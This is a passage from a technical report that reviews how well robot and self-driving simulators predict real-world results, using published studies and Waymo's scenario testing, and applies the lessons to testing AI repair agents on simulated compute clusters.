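Kadian and colleagues simulated a replica of the room where they tested their robot. Public benchmarks usually don't replicate anyone's setup, so their scores may be a poor guide to how a particular robot will perform. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, tested five vision networks that turn camera images into a compact form for a robot policy to use. The SRCC was −0.475 between the networks' results on CortexBench, a set of 17 simulated tasks, and their results on real robots that pushed a cube, reached for a position, picked up a bottle and opened a drawer.

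The team also built simulations of its own four tasks, with matching robots, objects and camera positions, and the same number of training demonstrations as on the real robots. Both in simulation and on the real robots, they tested the last version of each policy from training, because testing versions to find the best one would take too long on hardware. They did not tune the physics closely. The SRCC with these simulations was 0.895.

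The correlation of 0.895 partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, because each point is one network on one task. Networks succeeded at reaching about 90% of the time in both simulation and the real world, and at pushing the cube about 40% of the time. When calculated separately for each task from the published success rates, the correlation is between 0.66 and 0.79. These lower figures still show decent agreement, and they are a better guide than 0.895 to how well the simulations would help someone choose a network.

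The correlation between the networks' overall CortexBench scores and their average real-world success on the four tasks is close to zero, so the negative figure doesn't mean that CortexBench ranked the networks backwards. The benchmark was uninformative for these tasks. A public benchmark for repair agents could easily be just as uninformative about one company's cluster, and the company wouldn't know without real runs of its own.

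The matched simulations predicted how useful each network would be, but they did not produce policies that worked on a robot. In the comparison above, the real robots ran policies trained on real demonstrations. When Silwal and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on the robots, those that had reached the target position in 80–97% of simulated runs never reached it. A simulated cluster could therefore help a team choose a language model for its agent, even if an agent trained on that cluster would fail on the real one.

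### Three simulators compared

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared three simulators. It tested five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: different appearance (such as lighting or blur), different layout, different instruction wording, and unfamiliar objects. The study included 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

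The simulators were SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues built in the work that introduced MMRV, and two later ones, VLA-Arena and REALM. The average Spearman correlation with the real rankings was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, but leaving that test out for the other two doesn't change the order of the three.

The researchers also asked whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. For each policy, they gave the least harmful change a value of 0 and the most harmful a value of 1, and placed the others in between in proportion to their harm. For example, if a policy succeeds 60% of the time with a changed appearance, 50% with new wording, 40% with a new layout and 20% with unfamiliar objects, the values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the averages over the five policies.

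| | Appearance | Wording | Layout | Unfamiliar objects | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested | 0.400 |

On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt every policy's performance most. The kinds of change had the same order of difficulty in REALM's simulation as on real robots. In VLA-Arena's simulation, a new layout did the most harm and unfamiliar objects did much less, so a developer relying on it would probably have worked on the wrong weakness. VLA-Arena also misranked GR00T N1.7, which coped best with changed appearance on real robots but came fourth of five in the simulation.

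The more realistic a simulator's failures were, the more accurately it ranked the policies. The researchers conclude that a reliable simulator should make policies fail as they do in the real world. That is a sensible aim, but the link between realistic failures and accurate ranking rests on only three simulators. The team had also modified REALM's layout test so that the target object moved, so the result applies to an improved version of REALM.

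Having only five policies also limits the ranking results. The difference of 0.125 between REALM and VLA-Arena equals little more than swapping one pair of neighbours in each list. Some reversals may be due to chance, because each real success rate comes from about 45 runs, five per task. That gives it a standard error of around 7 percentage points when the rate is near 50%.

The policies in the same study had learned mostly from real images, so some of their failures in REALM came from the simulation's unfamiliar look. To make the scores more informative, the researchers gave each policy a little extra training on simulated demonstrations and tested it again. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the failure patterns moved closer to the real ones. Some policies became worse at some tasks, but that didn't matter because the extra training wasn't meant to improve their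 performance.

Extra training with ten demonstrations per task worked better than with five, but with twenty, the failure patterns matched less well than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks, so changes such as new wording no longer affected them as they would in reality. A tester could similarly give a cluster agent a short guide to the mock's commands and a few practice incidents, but too much practice could teach it to handle the mock rather than do the job.

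### Simulators learned from video

Building a simulator like REALM takes a lot of work because someone has to model every object and its physics. A learned video simulator avoids most of this work by using a neural network to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's latest action. The policy chooses an action from the predicted image, the network predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats, so the test is closed-loop even without a physical robot or objects.

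*RoboWorld* describes a simulator of this kind, trained on recordings of real robot arms. Each test starts with a photograph from RoboArena, a large evaluation of policies on real robots, and the simulator generates everything after it. The Pearson correlation of 0.989 mentioned earlier is between the simulator's results and RoboArena's leaderboard. It comes from 4,186 runs, which took about 100 hours of GPU time in total.

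GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored each policy from the generated videos. Objects in these videos sometimes vanish, and pass-or-fail scoring counts that against the policy. The developers therefore used a scale from 0 to 5 that gives credit for progress made before a glitch. They also told GPT-4o to assess success only from the two fixed cameras, because glitches are most common in the view from the robot's wrist. With both measures, the Spearman correlation with the leaderboard was 0.970. It fell to 0.922 with pass-or-fail scoring and to 0.862 when GPT-4o also used the wrist camera to assess success. The policies and the simulator were the same each time, so these differences came from the scoring alone.

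AI judges also make mistakes on real video. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the best of 13 detectors in a test called FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at deciding whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. If such errors affect every policy about equally, the ranking of policies can still be right, but the absolute success rates will be wrong. Cluster testers can judge success more easily because they know which fault they injected and can check whether the training job resumes and makes progress.

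RoboWorld also edited the starting photographs to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The correlation with RoboArena was still 0.970. But RoboArena's real tests didn't take place in spacecraft or mines, so this result shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed, not how they would do in those places. Likewise, invented incidents on a simulated cluster may well be useful for finding weaknesses, but agreement with scores on ordinary incidents doesn't validate them.

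Google's Gemini Robotics team has built an evaluator on Veo, a large video generator. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe it as a way to assess safety and performance in ordinary and unfamiliar situations, but note that such systems are often closed to outside researchers. Their own simulator is much smaller. It learns each task from about 600 recordings of a robot handling the objects, which one person can collect in six hours. They tested four kinds of policy, at various stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. Performance in the simulator correlated strongly with real performance on all four tasks. But the starting arrangements came from the range the simulator had trained on, so the study provides little evidence about unusual situations.

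### Scores that are too low

Simulation can overstate or understate how well a robot performs. Wang and colleagues found slightly inflated scores in simulation on three of their four tasks, while *DREAM* reports lower scores in simulation than in the real world. Its developers film a tabletop, reconstruct it in 3D, and use the reconstruction as the visible background while a physics engine handles the robot and the movable objects. They ran three policies on two tasks in the reconstruction and on the real table, and the policies ranked in the same order in both settings on each task.

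Simulated scores usually fell 7 to 14 points short of the real ones, a difference of only one or two of the 15 trials per policy and task. The consistency of the shortfall is more convincing than its size, since no simulated score was higher than its real counterpart. The simulated scores also ranked the three policies correctly, but this is fairly weak evidence because a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

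Average scores from other paired tests vary in the same way. In this table a perfect score is 1.

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, sliding on (route score) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Kadian and colleagues, sliding off (route score) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Silwal and colleagues, matched simulations | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Badithela and colleagues, single-task policy | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, four positions | 0.82 | 0.83 |
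| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, three positions | 0.93 | 0.98 |

None of these averages is wildly wrong, but some are too high and others too low, and in Habitat changing a single setting turned an overestimate into an underestimate. It would therefore be unsafe to correct a new simulator's score by subtracting a typical error from this table. Some of the agreement also comes from tuning. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the lighting in their simulator until their policies succeeded as often as possible. That is reasonable if poor lighting was causing false alarms, but it makes the close match in the averages less impressive.

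What an agent can see and undo may matter more than any of this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, that gives AI coding agents the same simulated robot tasks under different conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full internal state and reset without limit, but 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and normally couldn't reset. A simulated cluster would give an agent equivalent advantages if it revealed which machine was faulty or restored itself after each failed repair.

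### How much robot time simulation saved

Badithela and colleagues achieved the 20–25% saving with SureSim in two experiments on a robot arm. In the first, they tested how well a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate could handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, then tested 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and another 700 in simulation only. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7, and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials. This was well short of the theoretical saving of nearly half, probably in large part because SureSim's intervals are conservative.

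The second policy was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose model that they trained further on seven objects. Each test placed an object at one of four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%.

When they then left out the fourth position, which was the hardest, no version of SureSim did better than real runs alone. On the remaining positions, the policy averaged 0.98 in the real world and 0.93 in simulation, but the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. Both scores had been lower at the fourth position, which evidently accounted for most of the earlier correlation. Among the remaining attempts, the simulated scores didn't predict which would fail. Real scores had a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so correcting the simulator added more uncertainty than the real runs had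 to begin with.

This is a problem for cluster operators, who will want agents that almost never fail. Simulation can reduce the number of real runs needed while an agent still fails on whole classes of incident, both in the simulator and on the real cluster. Once the agent solves nearly everything, the few remaining failures may depend on details that the simulator lacks. A simulator that was useful for testing an early version of an agent may therefore be no help in certifying the final one, even if its average score is within a few points of the real one.

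### Which kind of agreement a cluster test needs

The robot results are fairly encouraging about using a simulator to rank agents, provided it closely matches the team's own setup. But they offer no reliable way to predict even whether the simulator will overstate or understate an agent's real success rate, so a team that wants to let an agent work unsupervised still has to test it on real machines.

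Researchers have studied the failure pattern least, but it may matter most for clusters, because a test rarely has the same mix of faults as production. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of network faults and 50% of storage faults on the real cluster, but 50% of network faults and 90% of storage faults in the simulator. In a test with equal numbers of each, the agent scores 70% in both settings, so the simulator looks perfectly accurate. If 80% of the faults in production are storage faults and the rest are network faults, the simulator's figures predict a success rate of 82%, but the true rate is 58%.

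To catch such an error, the team has to spread its real runs over the types of fault and compare results within each type, which takes many runs. If the team divides a hundred real runs among four types of fault, each rate is uncertain by about 20 points, compared with 10 for the overall rate. A hundred runs would be enough to expose the reversal in this example, but not a difference of 10 points.

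## Driving systems tested both in simulation and on the track

A paired test can show that a simulator's results differ from reality without showing which part of the simulator causes the difference. To find that part, engineers who test self-driving cars use several intermediate kinds of test between full simulation and a drive on the road. Some parts are real and others simulated in these tests, so the engineers can see between which tests a result changes.

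### From software to the road

In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the real driving software runs in a simulated world. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds physical equipment, often the computer that will control the car, and feeds it simulated inputs, so real delays and hardware faults can affect the result. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives around a track, but its software receives images from a simulator in which a virtual copy of the car follows the real one's movements. *Mixed-reality* testing adds virtual obstacles to the data from the car's own cameras and other sensors. The next stage uses real obstacles on a closed track, and the last takes place on public roads.

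The table shows a typical arrangement.

| | Car's computer | Vehicle motion | Sensor data | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | stand-in | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | real | simulated | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real | real, with additions | virtual |
| Closed track | real | real | real | real, often dummies |

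Set-ups vary widely, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that the names of these test types do not settle which parts are real. Companies also don't always run the tests in order. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies. Nearly all described using several of these test types, but they chose among them according to what they needed to find out, and sometimes returned to an earlier type as the software changed. One described critical failures that happened only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, a problem for which none of the nine had a general solution. Deng and colleagues' defective GPU presented the same problem.

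### One small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving software in four of these tests. They used a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor on an indoor track about four metres across, and built a matching simulator. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car so that its virtual copy could follow it.

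The researchers tested two driving systems. The first was end-to-end, with a single neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The second was modular, with separate programs that found obstacles in depth data, planned a path around them and steered along it. Each system drove an easy course, a harder one with obstacles on and just after a bend, and a track in a room where the end-to-end system had never trained. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

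| Failed runs | Real | Mixed reality | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

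With the end-to-end system, full simulation produced failures on the hard course that the real car didn't have, and it missed the real car's failures in the new room. The totals over all three courses look similar, at 3 failures in 13 real runs and 5 in 13 simulated ones, but none of the simulated failures came on a course where the real car failed.

The team then measured the separate gaps. For the *actuation gap*, the difference in how the car moves, they sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. Going straight, the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres farther than the real car, which travelled 2.87 metres. The simulated car's turning radius averaged about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests had almost none of these errors, which is close to guaranteed because the moving car is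 the real one. Even so, the car's stopping distance was 5 centimetres too long in these tests, while in full simulation it was 2 centimetres too short.

Adding real motion did not stop the end-to-end system from failing every time on the hard course. The team compared paths using the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest separation between two paths when their points are matched in order. By this measure, the simulated path was 3.25 metres from the real one, and the vehicle-in-the-loop path was 3.55 metres from it. With mixed reality, the distance fell to 0.30 metres and the system stopped failing.

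The difference was in the camera data. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacle scenes scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The average depth error also fell, from about 11 centimetres in simulation to 4 in mixed reality. Mixed reality has an advantage on these measures because most of each image comes from the real camera. Its virtual obstacles matched real ones less well away from the centre of the view. When the team placed two obstacles side by side 160 centimetres ahead, the overlap between the virtual and real positions was only 0.29, where 1 is an exact match.

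To test the cause directly, the team bypassed the modular system's obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs on the hard course then succeeded, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. So the real failures came from errors in obstacle detection, which had not appeared in simulation because the simulator provided clean depth data.

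The study included few runs. The modular system failed four real runs on the hard course and no simulated ones, but if those four failures had been equally likely to fall anywhere among the sixteen runs, they would have been all in real runs or all in simulated ones about 8% of the time. The experiment with true positions makes chance a less likely explanation. The study also can't show that perception generally matters more than motion, because its end-to-end system was trained only on real images, so simulated ones were bound to be unfamiliar, and a small indoor car is an undemanding test of a model of vehicle motion. The driving software ran on a workstation in all four kinds of test, so the study has no hardware-in-the-loop results.

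The vehicle-in-the-loop result is the most useful for cluster tests. The team made an expensive part of the test real, but the verdicts for one system did not improve because that part was not the source of the problem. Similarly, an agent working on real GPUs might still get misleading results if the tester writes the logs the agent reads.

### Simulated failures repeated with a full-size car

An earlier experiment used a full-size car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the pause. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

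The team chose seven of these tests to repeat on a track in California. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, and put a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. In simulation, two of the seven tests had been unsafe, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day doing around 25 runs.

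The two tests that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy. The five that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres in a test where the simulated distance had been 5.85 metres.

The simulator was clearly good at finding dangerous cases, but it passed so many more tests than it failed that most of the unsafe ones could still be among the passes, even if 93.3% of passes are safe on the track. If both shares held across all 1,294 tests, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, since the near miss came from one of the three borderline cases and the comfortably safe cases had no unsafe runs. But those cases had only five runs in total, too few to rule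 out an unsafe rate of several percent. A cluster team that reruns only simulated failures on real machines would never find out how many of the simulated passes were wrong.

Some of the disagreement came from the track. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone had to watch a countdown and start it by hand. In one test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four of the runs and simulated each one five more times. The simulated paths were still much closer to one another than to the real path. Possible reasons include a slight hill that the simulator modelled poorly, differences in the sensor data, and the different computers that ran Apollo in the car and in the simulator.

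Cluster engineers will face the same difficulty when they inject faults into real machines. If a network link goes down two seconds late, after a job has saved its progress, the incident may be easier to handle. Engineers should record when each fault actually took effect and rerun the simulation with that timing before attributing the difference to the simulator.

### Two simulators, one driving system

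Track tests are slow, so researchers may want to check one simulator against another instead. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by using both to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The scene is deliberately simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it.

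A search program looked for dangerous situations in each simulator separately and produced 400 from each. The warning system missed the pedestrian at similar rates, in 229 of the PreScan situations and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. But when the team ran each simulator's situations in the other, only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34%) happened again in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures (90%) happened again in PreScan.

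Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur, 106 were no longer close calls because the car and the pedestrian moved differently and stayed further apart. The other 45 were still close calls, but the warning system detected the pedestrian. The conditions linked to failure also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, most failures involved a car going faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they depended mostly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that the system did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

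Selection probably explains part of the disagreement, because the search kept the situations that were most extreme in one simulator. The same effect occurs when picking the highest scorer among many agents. But selection can't explain all of the disagreement, because it should affect transfer in both directions, and one simulator's failures carried over far better than the other's.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) suggests making use of such disagreements. It tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that a result found in two simulators is less likely to be a quirk of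 one. Two simulators can still share a mistake, though, and the digital twin used to check their predictions is itself a simulation.

Disagreement between two test environments is probably more useful than agreement. If an agent fixes an incident on mocked hardware but not on a small live system, engineers have a good reason to try that incident on real machines. But they should leave these hand-picked incidents out of any estimate of the agent's success rate.

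### The same test with a different result

Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on another when nothing has changed. Programmers call such a test *flaky*. For *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati reran randomly generated tests in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. The share of tests whose verdict changed ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the safety requirement. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another. In a second, it drove normally on one run, but on another it veered off the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

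Other researchers have also found that repeated runs of the same simulated test can give different results. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran driving scenarios in CARLA for *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a third of those scenarios were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and rendering software. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds physics calculations and concurrently running programs to the possible causes. The cause may also be outside the simulator. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was deterministic, but the resulting paths still varied, either because of how Apollo exchanged messages with it or because of Apollo itself.

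Flakiness can distort comparisons between testing methods. Amini and colleagues compared two versions of the same random search, one that ran each test once and one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The second version found 12 to 888 more failures. A developer who reran every test could easily mistake the extra failures for evidence of a better way of choosing tests.

Forcing a simulator to give the same answer every time would be a mistake, because real outcomes also vary. The modular small car failed half its real runs on the hard course. It would also fail half its runs in a perfect simulator of that course, so one simulated run and one real run would disagree half the time. Testers need to compare failure rates over repeated runs instead of the results of single runs.

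On a simulated cluster, both the agent and the environment can vary between attempts. To test the environment alone, a tester can save the exact commands from one attempt and rerun them several times without the agent. If the commands fix the fault only some of the time, the variation comes from the environment. The tester would then have to find out whether a real cluster varies in the same way or the simulated one has a timing bug.

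### Recordings can favour the wrong planner

Driving researchers also have large collections of recorded journeys. The nuPlan benchmark, for instance, contains 1,300 hours of real driving, and researchers can use it to test planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in two ways. An open-loop test replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's proposed path matches the human driver's. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive a simulated car and measures outcomes such as progress and collisions.

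*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that planners' scores on recordings do not match their scores in closed-loop tests. In the closed-loop tests, a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading planners that had learned from data. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the benchmark's developers, similarly found that learned planners did well on recordings, but a simple set of rules for following other cars got the highest closed-loop scores.

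The likely reason is that a planner's mistakes don't carry over from one step to the next in a replay. If it steers slightly too far left at each step, the recording still continues from the human driver's position, so every error stays small. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and the car may end up somewhere no human driver in the training data ever was.

*Towards learning-based planning* points out that closed-loop results have their own bias. The other cars in the simulation followed rules much like the winning planner's, which may have given it an unfair advantage. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on the kind of test, but it doesn't show which ranking is right, because neither kind involved real driving.

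A cluster test could replay an incident and check whether the agent suggests the engineer's next command. This test would have the same weakness as an open-loop driving test. It would mark down a sensible repair that the engineer didn't try, and it wouldn't show whether the agent can recover after restarting the wrong machine. Replayed network traffic can also mislead, because a different scheduling decision would have changed the traffic. Closed-loop cluster tests avoid these problems but could have a bias like the one towards the rule-based planner. If the same language model wrote the simulated incidents and powers the agent, the faults may unfold the way the agent expects.

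### What 235 studies measured

An October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce some discrepancy, for instance by making images or traffic more realistic. Nearly all the studies report some kind of evaluation, but 15 of those that only propose an improvement never properly assess whether it works.

The reviewers sorted the measurements into four types: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report more than one type, nine report at least three, and three report all four. A study that measures only images can show that they have become more realistic, but not that the car now passes and fails the right tests. Measuring several types doesn't prove that a change in one caused a change in another. The reviewers could not determine how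 many studies trace a discrepancy through the car's behaviour to a changed test result.

The developers of the small-car experiment showed that this is possible by giving the planner the true obstacle positions. The reviewers want future studies to publish a table of how many paired tests passed in both simulation and the physical world, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and failed only in simulation. This would matter beyond research, since United Nations guidelines on driving tests also recommend comparing virtual results with physical ones. For a simulated cluster, producing this table takes no more runs than calculating the two success rates.

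### The same steps on a cluster

Cluster engineers could build a similar series of tests by replacing the simulated control software, network, GPUs and workload with real ones, one at a time. The control software consists of the programs that start jobs, assign machines and collect logs.

| | Control software | Network | GPUs | Workload | Problems that become testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software model | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | a poor overall plan |
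| Real control software | real | emulated | mocked | stand-in | wrong commands, failed restarts |
| Real network | real | real | mocked | generated traffic | bad links, congestion |
| Real GPUs | real | real | real | short test job | memory errors, driver crashes |
| Real workload | real | real | real | full training job | faults that need hours of training |

This order starts with the control software because it runs on ordinary computers and is cheapest to make real, but the earlier steps won't necessarily improve the accuracy of the results most. If an agent fails mostly because it misreads GPU errors, a real network will add cost and change the results very little, much as real motion changed little for the end-to-end car. The table also leaves out scale. A cluster can have all four parts real and still be too small to show some faults.

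Testers could also apply mixed reality to clusters by taking live telemetry from a healthy cluster and inserting the signs of a fault, so that the agent has to find the fault among real background noise. They would have to block the agent's commands from reaching the healthy jobs and work out what each command would have done. The inserted signs would also have to be consistent across machines. A hang stops every rank in the job, so changing one machine's log while the others show normal progress would produce an incident that could never happen.

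To find what causes a gap between simulated and real results, engineers can copy the small-car experiment and tell the agent which machine is faulty. If the agent then repairs the same incidents on both clusters, the gap probably comes from the telemetry or how the agent reads it. If a gap remains, they should check what happens when the agent acts, such as how long a restart takes or whether the job resumes from its last saved state.

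Swapping in one real part at a time can miss faults that depend on two parts together. For example, a collective operation might time out only when real GPUs send data in bursts over a real network, so making only one of them real would not reveal the fault. To catch such faults, engineers should also start with the fully real cluster and replace one part at a time with its simulated version. If replacing a part changes the verdicts, that part has to stay real in tests for that kind of fault, even if making it real had no effect when the rest of the cluster was simulated.

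## Scenario libraries, road records and rules for accepting simulated tests

Even a perfectly accurate simulator can't show how a car would handle a situation that nobody has thought to simulate. Companies that develop self-driving cars therefore keep scenario libraries, which are catalogues of test situations, and add new ones as they find them. A library of cluster incidents would serve the same purpose for repair agents, and its developers would also have to work out what is missing.

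### From a description to a test run

Many engineers define a scenario in three steps, using terms from PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words. A *logical* scenario gives a range for each quantity that can vary. A *concrete* scenario sets each of those quantities to one value so that a simulator can run it.

Take a cut-in, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car. The most important quantities are the difference in speed, $v$, and the gap between the cars when the slower one crosses the lane line. Suppose the automated car takes $t$ seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$, while the other car keeps its speed. The automated car avoids a collision if the gap is larger than

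$$d_{\min}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance the car closes before it brakes, and the second is the distance it closes while braking. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² to define the cut-ins that a car must handle. The table compares this with a driver who brakes just as hard but takes one second to start.

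| Speed difference | Smallest safe gap, braking after 0.35 s | Smallest safe gap, braking after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.8 m | 7.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.8 m | 18.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 24.0 m | 33.8 m |

At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the informative tests have gaps of about 12 to 18 metres, where the quick driver avoids the crash and the slow one doesn't. Both drivers would avoid the crash at 40 metres, and both would crash at 5.

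A full logical scenario would also vary the automated car's own speed, the time the other car takes to change lanes, and how hard that car brakes afterwards. Ten values for each of the five quantities would give 100,000 concrete scenarios, and ten kinds of weather would make it a million. Testers have to pick a sample, and the pass rate depends on their choice. A car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds needs a gap of 13.3 metres at a speed difference of 10 m/s. In tests with gaps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, it would fail one in five. But if only one such cut-in in a thousand on real roads leaves less than 13.3 metres, the car would fail 0.1% of those cut-ins.

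To estimate a crash rate, testers therefore need to know how often each situation arises:

$$\text{crashes per million miles}=\sum_k \lambda_k\,p_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the number of times situation $k$ arises per million miles, and $p_k$ is the probability that the car crashes when it does. Simulation can estimate $p_k$, but $\lambda_k$ has to come from records of real driving. Engineers can count common situations in driving logs, but for rare ones the logs give only a weak upper limit on $\lambda_k$. If a fleet drives a million miles without meeting a situation, engineers can be 95% confident only that the situation arises less than about three times per million miles.

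### Finding scenarios, and finding out what is missing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, builds its scenario library. Engineers start by combining types of road user, manoeuvre, road layout and traffic signal. They drop combinations that couldn't lead to a conflict or don't occur where the cars will drive. They then check the list against crash databases to make sure it covers every known type of crash. Police reports give little detail about the moments before a crash and omit many minor crashes, so the engineers also use video of ordinary drivers and recordings from Waymo's own cars.

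A scenario library built for one place may not suit another. When Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco, it found that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely there. Dangerous encounters were too rare to count directly, so its engineers used measures like pedestrian density to judge which kinds would become more common. They added scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

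Waymo also tested the library's coverage against new events. Engineers reviewed 419 cases where a test driver had taken control and a simulation then showed a collision. The library had no equivalent scenario for 106 of them (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but measuring the library's new coverage would require repeating the check with events from later drives.

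### Waymo's simulated collision tests

The library for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, each with another road user doing something surprising. Most of the simulations used sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers could then change the other road users' positions or speeds to create a near-collision without staging one.

Waymo compared its software with NIEON, a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are on the danger. The software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries for vehicles as a whole, for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and within each of 35 smaller groups of scenarios. Checking each group separately meant that good results in one couldn't offset bad ones in another. The software met the standard. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen, so the result doesn't estimate the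 crash rate.

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. These rules guard against a simulator that is too lenient, but the collision totals could match even if the simulated and real collisions happened in different scenarios. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists because the car has to be free to hit them, so they provide little evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the library.

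### Real crashes with a different driver

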